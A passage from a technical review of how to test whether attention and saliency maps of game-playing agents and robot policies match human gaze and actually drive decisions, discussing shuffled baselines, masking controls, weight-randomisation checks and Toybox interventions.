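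The triangle is also only one fixed scanpath, chosen by hand. The best fixed scanpath for each task might do better, which would shrink the image-specific part. As with EVA, swapping the learned scanpaths between images would give a fairer baseline. This would take little extra work, because the experimenters already have code that feeds one network's fixations to another.

Hassler and colleagues also checked whether policies trained with different seeds choose the same places. Given the same history of fixations, two policies for the same task put their next fixations at least 20% of the image's width apart on average. That is still closer than policies for different tasks, and much closer than random places. But random places are too weak a baseline, because the ImageNet policies all tend to look in a ring around the centre, which brings their fixations closer together even on pictures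 where they prioritise different content.

### A pattern that random fixations also show

Another way to judge whether a scanpath is human-like is to compare its general statistics with those of human scanpaths. When people view a scene, a long eye movement tends to precede a shorter one. The usual explanation is that they jump to a new region and then explore it in small steps. The same pattern in a network's scanpaths would seem to suggest a similar strategy.

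But Hassler and colleagues found that fixations placed uniformly at random show a negative link as well, because of how researchers usually process the data. To allow for differences between pictures, they subtract each scanpath's average movement length and divide by its standard deviation. The deviations from an average must sum to zero, so a longer movement has to be offset by shorter ones elsewhere in the same scanpath. For *n* unrelated lengths, the expected correlation between any two is

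$$-\frac{1}{n-1}$$

For three movements, the formula gives −0.5. In the simulation, random scanpaths had correlations of −0.48 for three movements, −0.19 for five and −0.06 for eight. These figures differ a little from the formula because successive movements share a fixation, which on its own produces a positive correlation of about 0.11.

Hassler and colleagues therefore compared all their results with those from random scanpaths of the same length. People viewing photographs showed a clearly stronger negative link than the random scanpaths did, but the networks did not. Without this baseline, all the networks would have seemed to show the same pattern as people.

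### Robots trained to attend where people look

Most robot policies take in whole camera images and have no need to choose glimpses. Gaze can still influence them during training. A vision-language-action model receives camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short series of movements. Inside it, the instruction gives each patch of the image an attention weight. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* adds a penalty when those weights differ from a map of gaze:

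$$L = L_{\mathrm{action}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(G \,\|\, S)$$

*G* is the share of gaze in each patch, *S* is the attention weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The robot doesn't need gaze data after training.

The study measures agreement as the share of gaze that falls in the ten patches with the most attention. This top-10 overlap was 19% with ordinary training and 51% with the penalty. The image has 16 × 16 = 256 patches, so ten patches chosen at random would contain 10/256, or 3.9%, of gaze on average. Even the ordinary model's overlap is nearly five times that.

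As with uniform AUC, though, ten fixed patches could also do far better than 3.9% if gaze keeps returning to the same part of the table. The study gives neither a shuffled baseline nor the score of average gaze. The shuffled version needs only a change of frame:

$$\mathrm{Overlap}_{\mathrm{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_t\sum_{s\neq t}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\mathrm{top}_{10}(S_t)} G_{s,j}$$

If the overlap stayed near 51% when the gaze came from other frames, the model would mainly have learned where gaze usually falls. Reporting the highest possible overlap would also help, because when gaze spreads over many patches, even the ten most looked-at ones may hold little more than half of it.

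The gaze data come from a network that predicts where people look in first-person video. The penalty trains the model to match those predictions, so overlap with them should rise if training works. To check the predictions, the experimenters recorded where real people looked in the simulated robot videos and compared the 32 most looked-at patches with the 32 with the highest predicted gaze. The overlap, as a share of all patches in either set, was 68.6%. Two random sets of 32 patches would overlap by about 7%, but a fixed pattern could again account for much of the difference.

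### Which attention targets help a robot succeed

Task success is better evidence that the gaze was useful, particularly when experimenters compare gaze with other attention targets. *GazeAct* makes this comparison on a physical robot. Twenty people operated the robot's arms while watching its camera feed on a screen, and an eye tracker recorded their gaze 300 times a second. They produced 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker or putting a cup on a plate. The table shows results for six of those tasks alongside the earlier study's results for ten simulated tasks.

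| Attention target during training | Simulated tasks, success | GazeAct's tasks, success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 59.5% |
| Equal attention everywhere | 57.1% | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | – | 55.5% |
| Gaze predicted from single frames | 86.3% | – |
| Gaze predicted from video | 95.5% | 67.2% |
| The same predictor, adjusted to recorded gaze | 94.8% | – |
| Gaze recorded from the operators | – | 73.5% |

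A central target makes the physical robot slightly worse than no target, so centre bias can't be the reason that gaze helps. Equal attention everywhere does even more harm, so the mere presence of a penalty can't be the reason either. Recorded gaze also beats predicted gaze on all six tasks. If each success rate is based on 100 attempts per task, as in GazeAct's main results, the difference of 6.3 points has a standard error of about 2.6 points. This standard error accounts for chance variation between attempts but not for differences between training runs.

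In simulation, two of the ten tasks account for more than four-fifths of the rise in average success from 85.9% to 95.5%. On one of them, picking up a bowl next to a plate, success rose from 50% to 100%. Success fell on two other tasks.

Neither study trained a robot on average gaze or on gaze from the wrong moment, and the central target is a poor substitute for either. Two of the cameras in GazeAct sit on the robot's wrists, where the gripper stays in roughly the same part of the picture as the arm moves. A fixed target at the gripper's tip could therefore help throughout, even if it were far from the centre. This possibility is worth testing because shuffling the gaze between training examples hardly changed accuracy in the study of models that answer questions about images.

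Even with real gaze, some of GazeAct's targets are static. The operator looks at one camera view at a time, and software works out the matching place in the others. In a check on five tasks, it succeeded for 71% of targets in the right wrist camera and 79% in the left. When it fails, the target for that view is the centre of the image. Central targets seem to do harm, so real gaze might have helped even more without these failures.

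Both studies got their best results with a weak penalty, λ = 0.001. Raising λ to 10 cut success to 38.0% on GazeAct's six tasks and to an average of 41.6% across four sets of simulated tasks, far below training without gaze. Neither study reports how much attention overlapped with gaze at that setting, but a stronger penalty should bring the two closer. If it did, the robots whose attention best matched human gaze also succeeded least often.

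Success rates also don't show how the gaze helped. The penalty applies to the attention from the instruction to the image, but the part of the network that produces movements has its own attention and can read every patch directly. A robot's attention map could therefore closely resemble a human's while its movements depend on patches that have little weight in the map.

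## Testing whether decisions depend on the attended regions

A map with a high shuffled AUC changes with human gaze from frame to frame. The agent's actions may still not depend on the regions the map marks, because people and the network's early layers may both respond to whatever moves, even if the later layers ignore it.

An agent's attention map can also be right even if it scores poorly against human gaze. The agent may depend on things that people remember or see out of the corner of the eye, as Krauss and Yairi's masking results suggest. It may also need less information than people do. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, yet as the ball approached, its blur maps marked little except its own paddle. They think the agent had learned to exploit the predictable movement of the opponent and ball.

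To measure decision dependence, an experimenter has to alter a region and see what happens to the action. One simple measure for a region *r* on frame *t* is

$$D_t(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid I_t) - \pi(a \mid I_t^{r})\big|$$

where π(*a* | *I<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability of action *a* and *I<sub>t</sub><sup>r</sup>* is the frame with the region altered. *D* is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if they no longer overlap at all. In the example near the start, where blurring the ball cut the probability of moving left from 73% to 40%, *D* is 0.33. Raising every logit by 1 gives a *D* of 0.

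### Deleting and blocking attention

Mott and colleagues tested their agent's built-in maps by deleting the low attention weights. Over 15 runs with the deletion and 15 without, the agent kept 88% ± 11% of its score in Breakout, 89% ± 13% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% ± 12% in Space Invaders and 116% ± 29% in Seaquest. None of these clearly differs from 100%, but the margins are wide enough that the agent could have lost a fifth of its score in Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man.

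So the agent can apparently do without the dark regions of its attention map. The deletion left the bright regions intact, so it didn't test whether the agent needs them. A natural next step would be to keep the current frame's content but use the agent's attention weights from a different frame. If the agent played just as well, the changes in its map from frame to frame would not matter to its play.

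Mott and colleagues came close to this test when they trained agents whose queries never changed. The map could still respond to the frame, but not to what the agent remembered. They report large drops on six of seven games, but their listed scores show only five. Enduro stayed the same, and Seaquest rose from 28% to 1,436% of the human level. Because these agents were newly trained, the comparison shows how fixed queries affect learning, not how much the original agent relied on its changing queries.

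In robot policies, image information can also reach the actions through routes that a map of attention from actions to image leaves out. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked whole attention routes in two policies and ran 200 simulated episodes per set of tasks. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, stopping the action part from reading the image cut the π<sub>0.5</sub> policy's success rate from 98.5% to 0%. The same block cut OpenVLA's only from 75.5% to 44%. OpenVLA's success rate dropped to 0% when they either blocked attention between image and text at an earlier stage or stopped the action part from reading the text. The instruction's tokens had probably already absorbed information from the image, which the action part could then read from the text.

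An attention map can stay nearly the same while the computation changes. *STAR* (2026) describes a method that alters a robot policy's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers. With this change, the share of attention on the task's object stayed close to its original level.

### Hint pixels

Researchers can plant a cue to know in advance what an agent should depend on. Greydanus and colleagues gave one group of agents hint pixels showing an expert's preferred move, and gave a control group random hints, so the control agents had to use the game itself. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but they could by using blur maps in all three games.

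Thirty-one students also watched videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout. The share who picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy was 35.5% without maps and 58.1% with them. With the maps, 25.8% still preferred the agent that used the hints, and 16.1% couldn't tell.

This is good evidence that blur maps can reveal a strong dependence on one known region. But the hints never moved, so a correct map of them is nearly static. Its shuffled AUC would be about 0.5, whether scored against human gaze or the hints' own positions. Moving the hints on each frame would test whether the map can track a moving dependence. Changing the hint on single frames would show how often the agent follows it.

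### Changing the game instead of the pixels

People often infer more from a map than which regions matter. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of their own with Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets experimenters set the game state directly. Changing the state avoids blurred or blanked-out images that the game would never show.

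In Breakout, maps often highlight a gap in the bricks, which suggests that the agent aims the ball at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the whole brick pattern sideways. The highlight on the gap faded when the pattern moved one way and grew stronger when it moved the other way. Because the highlight depended on where the gap was, the agent probably does not aim at tunnels in general.

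In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as prominent in the agent's attention map as the player's character. Researchers froze the display, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to 0 every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected the rewards the agent collected, usually because the agent died early, while the display stayed about as prominent as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in the map was between 0.041 and 0.274.

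Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps like these don't determine behaviour. That seems right, but the map also marked the score correctly, since the agent's play did depend on it. Like the oxygen bar, the score display never moves, so marking it would not raise a map's shuffled AUC.

The last claim was that enemies become more prominent as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies fitted the claim: its distance and prominence had a correlation of −0.275, with a very small p-value. When the experimenters moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was −0.028, so watching it only in ordinary play would have led to the wrong conclusion.

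A claim based on a map can fail because the map is faulty or because the person misread it, as Huber, Limmer and André (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. The Breakout agent may treat gaps on the left and right differently, in which case the change in its map was correct. The experiments covered only two games and one type of agent. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes wouldn't work well on agents with memory.

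Adding an object can reveal a dependence that removing one would miss. Mott and colleagues describe "trip wires" in Space Invaders, places on either side of the ship that the agent attends to even when they are empty. If a bullet crosses one, the ship moves away. Blurring an empty trip wire changes nothing, but pasting a bullet there should make the agent dodge. They ran a test of this kind in Seaquest by adding an extra fish. The agent fired at it, turned away, then turned back and fired again when the fish was still there. They show only one sequence, so it isn't clear how reliably this happens.

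### Randomising the network's weights

A map can't explain what a network has learned if it looks the same after the trained weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several methods on image classifiers by randomizing the weights layer by layer, from the output back toward the input. Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map throughout. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

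They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. Plain gradients changed again, while guided backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the image.

Failing these checks is strong evidence against a method, but passing them is only weak evidence for it, because a map that marked arbitrary places determined by the weights would pass too. The outcome also depends on the pictures. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained two objects and the network learned to name one of them.

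Huber and colleagues ran the weight check on deep Q-networks for four Atari games, with 1,000 states per game. Of the five kinds of perturbation map they tested, the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues stood out because they changed little when the output layer became random. The formula suggests why. If *h* and *h*′ are the activations of the last hidden layer before and after the blur, and *W* holds the weights of the output layer, then

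$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W(h-h')\rVert^2$$

If the output layer has *n* actions and independent random weights with mean 0 and variance σ², the expected value of half the squared change in its outputs is ½*n*σ²‖*h* − *h*′‖², where *h* and *h*′ are the hidden layer's activations before and after a disturbance. A random output layer therefore roughly preserves the pattern of what disturbs the hidden layer, whether or not the trained output layer uses it.

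When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action instead of all actions, the maps depended much more on the trained weights. Their agents estimate rewards rather than action probabilities, but the maps that Guo and colleagues compared with gaze are also based on the formula that scores all actions. Those maps may therefore partly show what disturbs the network in general.

### Uncovering the screen a few pixels at a time

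*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another check, which Huber and colleagues also used. It starts with every pixel in a frame hidden, then uncovers the pixels the map ranks as most important first. If the map is right, the network's output for the chosen action should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, and measured the area under the resulting curve.

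The experiment measured both the estimated value of the chosen action and its advantage, which is how far that value exceeds the average over all actions. Advantage is more closely related to which action the agent chooses. The table compares the advantage for blur maps and maps of random noise, with the hidden pixels either black or random. Higher values are better.

| Game | Blur map, black pixels | Noise map, black pixels | Blur map, random pixels | Noise map, random pixels |
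|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 0.15 | 0.06 | −0.03 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.19 | 0.07 | −1.52 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The blur maps do best in all four games when the hidden pixels are replaced with black, but only in Pac-Man when they are replaced with random values. Results for other methods vary even more. In Pac-Man, maps made by covering patches with black squares scored 1.23 with black replacement pixels and −0.52 with random ones. Maps made with grey squares scored −0.13 and 0.44, respectively. A test like this partly measures whether it removes information in the same way as the method that made the map.

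Noise is also too weak a baseline. A static map of the maze would probably uncover useful pixels sooner than noise, even though it doesn't depend on the current frame. The agent's own map from a different frame would be a better comparison.

### Two balls in Pong

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined attention maps with behavioural tests. They traced each agent's output back through its layers to the pixels, then added up the share of the output attributed to each object. They averaged these totals over the same 50 frames to produce each profile.

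Their custom Pong has three variants. The baseline has one ball and ordinary scoring. The distractor variant adds a second ball that brings no reward. In the dual variant, hitting the second ball earns a point and missing it loses one. Agents from the baseline and distractor variants gave most of their attention to the first ball, and agents from the dual variant gave more to the second.

Beylier and colleagues then tested 20 agents from each variant in 100 trials where an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball that had received the most attention. Those from the distractor variant still sometimes went for the worthless ball, which also still received some of their attention.

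The match is encouraging, but most of it would be expected from the rewards alone. An agent that earns points by hitting the second ball should both process it and chase it, even if the profile measured only processing. Comparing agents within one variant would be more informative, to see whether those that attend more to the worthless ball also chase it more. Beylier and colleagues themselves write that attention profiles alone can't establish whether a policy uses the features it attends to.

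They also swapped the balls' colours, to check that agents weren't simply drawn to a particular pixel value. But the agents see the game in greyscale, where the white and yellow balls have values of about 236 and 226 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the swap barely changed the input.

Their Breakout experiment is stronger. By the end of training, agents using two value-based algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, had around 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with around 20% for A2C and PPO agents. Changing the bricks' colour removed nearly all of the DQN and QR-DQN agents' reward and had almost no effect on the others. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and wall affected none of the agents, so the number of changed pixels alone does not explain the drop in reward.

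Algorithms differ in many ways, so Beylier and colleagues also varied one setting, the number of past moves that the value-based agents store and learn from. Storing more moves raised attention to the bricks from about 25% to 60% and made DQN agents more vulnerable to the colour change. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each result averages only three agents. These results concern average attention to an object, so they don't show whether a map follows decisions from one frame to the next.

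### Shuffled AUC with decision-based positives

The shuffled control carries over if decisions take the place of gaze. The positives are now the places whose alteration changes the action on this frame, and the comparison points are such places from other frames:

1. Divide frame *t* into patches. Replace each patch in turn with the same patch from another frame, restoring the agent's memory each time.
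2. Call a patch decisive if *D<sub>t</sub>* exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, or if the most probable action changes. Let *P<sub>t</sub>* be the set of decisive patches.
3. Leave out frames with no decisive patches and report how many there were.
4. Compute the AUC of the agent's map with *P<sub>t</sub>* as positives and *P<sub>s</sub>* from each other frame as comparison points.

In symbols,

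$$\mathrm{sAUC}_{\mathrm{decision}} = \frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_t\sum_{s\neq t}\mathrm{AUC}(M_t;\,P_t,\,P_s)$$

where *T* is the number of remaining frames. A static map averages exactly 0.5, for the same reason as before, and the map-swap test gives the chance level for a particular agent. Pasting in a patch from another frame has an advantage over blurring, because it can put a different level on the oxygen bar or an enemy on an empty trip wire. It can also cut objects in half, so several replacements per patch are better than one.

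Suppose a Seaquest agent bases its action on the oxygen bar in 40% of frames and on an enemy in the other 60%, and each frame has one decisive patch. The bar and the enemy each cover 2% of the screen, and 5% of the decisive patches from other frames fall on the enemy's current position.

| Map | AUC against the whole screen | AUC against other frames' decisive patches |
|---|---|---|
| Always marks the bar | 0.69 | 0.50 |
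| Always marks the enemy | 0.79 | 0.775 |
| Marks whichever one the agent is using | 0.99 | 0.905 |

With gaze data, a high score for marking a fixed region may only reflect a viewing habit. Here the first map's 0.69 reflects a real dependence, because the agent does use the bar. Its shuffled score of 0.50 means that the map doesn't show *when* the agent uses it. Both columns are necessary because the shuffled score alone would hide the dependence.

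Subtracting an average map has the same drawback. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) subtracts each robot policy's mean attention over 100 reference frames before displaying its maps. This brings out changes in attention but would hide a region that the policy constantly attends to.

### Masks of equal area

Masking one patch at a time misses cases where the agent can get the same information from two places. Masking all the attended regions at once catches these cases, but a large mask can change the action whatever it covers. In *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025), masking the image region an agent had relied on worsened its Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, by 0.029 over 77 cases. Comparing this change with the effect of same-sized masks elsewhere would show how much of it is specific to that region.

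Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *See like a Robot*, ran such a control on a robot policy that receives ordinary images and the 3D position of every pixel. Hiding the positions of the target object and the robot lowered the policy's success rate. When masks of the same size were shifted or scattered, the success rate was 51.5% and 52.5% respectively, close to the 52.9% without a mask.

For an attention map, the agent's own map from another frame gives a stricter control. Let top<sub>k</sub>(*M*) be the *k* patches with the highest values in a map. The frame-specific effect is

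$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_t\sum_{s\neq t}\Big[D_t\big(\mathrm{top}_k(M_t)\big) - D_t\big(\mathrm{top}_k(M_s)\big)\Big]$$

Both masks cover *k* patches of the same frame, so only their positions differ. For a static map, Δ is exactly 0.

Adding a random mask makes it possible to separate the effects of the area covered, the map's usual layout, and the current state. Suppose masking the places marked on the current frame changes the most probable action on 30% of frames, masking those marked on another frame changes it on 12%, and masking random places changes it on 5%. Then about 5 points come from covering that much of the screen, 7 from the map's usual layout, and 18 from the places it marks on this frame in particular.

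The current map is also more likely than a map from another frame to cover objects, and erasing an object may disturb the network even if its decisions don't normally depend on that object. Masking an equally noticeable object that the map doesn't mark would help check for this.

Experimenters can apply the same idea to built-in attention without altering the picture, much as Hassler and colleagues swapped the policies that choose a network's fixations. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) does this with models that answer questions about images. The experimenters kept the total attention on the image fixed and changed only where it went, using either a distribution from another stage of the model's reasoning or an equally concentrated one over random places. Redirecting attention changed the answers, but even an ideal distribution recovered only 49% to 60% of the answers that the full method had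 gained, so much of the gain came from something other than where the model attended.

### When the map is itself made by perturbation

These tests become circular if the map comes from the same alteration that defines the positives. Suppose an experimenter makes the map by blurring each patch in turn and measuring the effect, then labels the patches with the largest effects as decisive. The map ranks every decisive patch above the rest of the frame, so its ordinary AUC is 1 whatever the agent has learned. The shuffled AUC will also be high if the decisive patches move from frame to frame.

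Huber and colleagues avoided a test that deletes pixels because it is too similar to how perturbation maps are made. This only partly solved the problem, because they chose each method's settings by its score on the insertion test and then compared the methods on the same test.

The circularity can be hard to notice when a model is trained to produce the map. Zhu and colleagues train part of their robot policy to predict which image regions change its actions when altered. The output looks like an ordinary attention map, but testing it with the same alterations would mostly measure how well that part learned to make this prediction.

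A perturbation map can still be tested fairly if the test uses a different alteration from the one that produced the map. An experimenter could make the map by blurring and define the positives by moving or removing objects in the game state, as Toybox allows. It also helps to define the positives by a different outcome, such as whether the agent loses a life within the next few seconds. Built-in attention maps don't have this problem unless their training used such alterations.

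### Reading gaze and decision tests together

In the table, a map agrees with gaze if its shuffled AUC is above the chance level found by swapping maps. The action's dependence on the attended regions is frame-specific if masking the regions in the current frame's map changes the action more than masking the regions in another frame's map. The dependence is fixed if both masks change the action equally, and more than random masks do.

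| Agrees with gaze? | Does the action depend on the marked places? | What the combination means |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, frame-specific | The agent uses what people are looking at, though it may respond to it badly, like the Ms. Pac-Man agent that ran into a ghost. |
| Yes | Yes, but fixed | The map follows things people watch, but the agent depends on the part of the map that stays put, such as a gauge. |
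| Yes | No | The map follows things people watch, and the policy ignores them or gets the information by another route. |
| No | Yes, frame-specific | The agent uses changing information that people ignore, remember or see peripherally. |
| No | Yes, but fixed | The agent reads a fixed place, such as the oxygen bar, the score or a planted hint. |
| No | No | The map explains neither gaze nor actions, or the alteration was the wrong kind, as with blurring an empty trip wire. |
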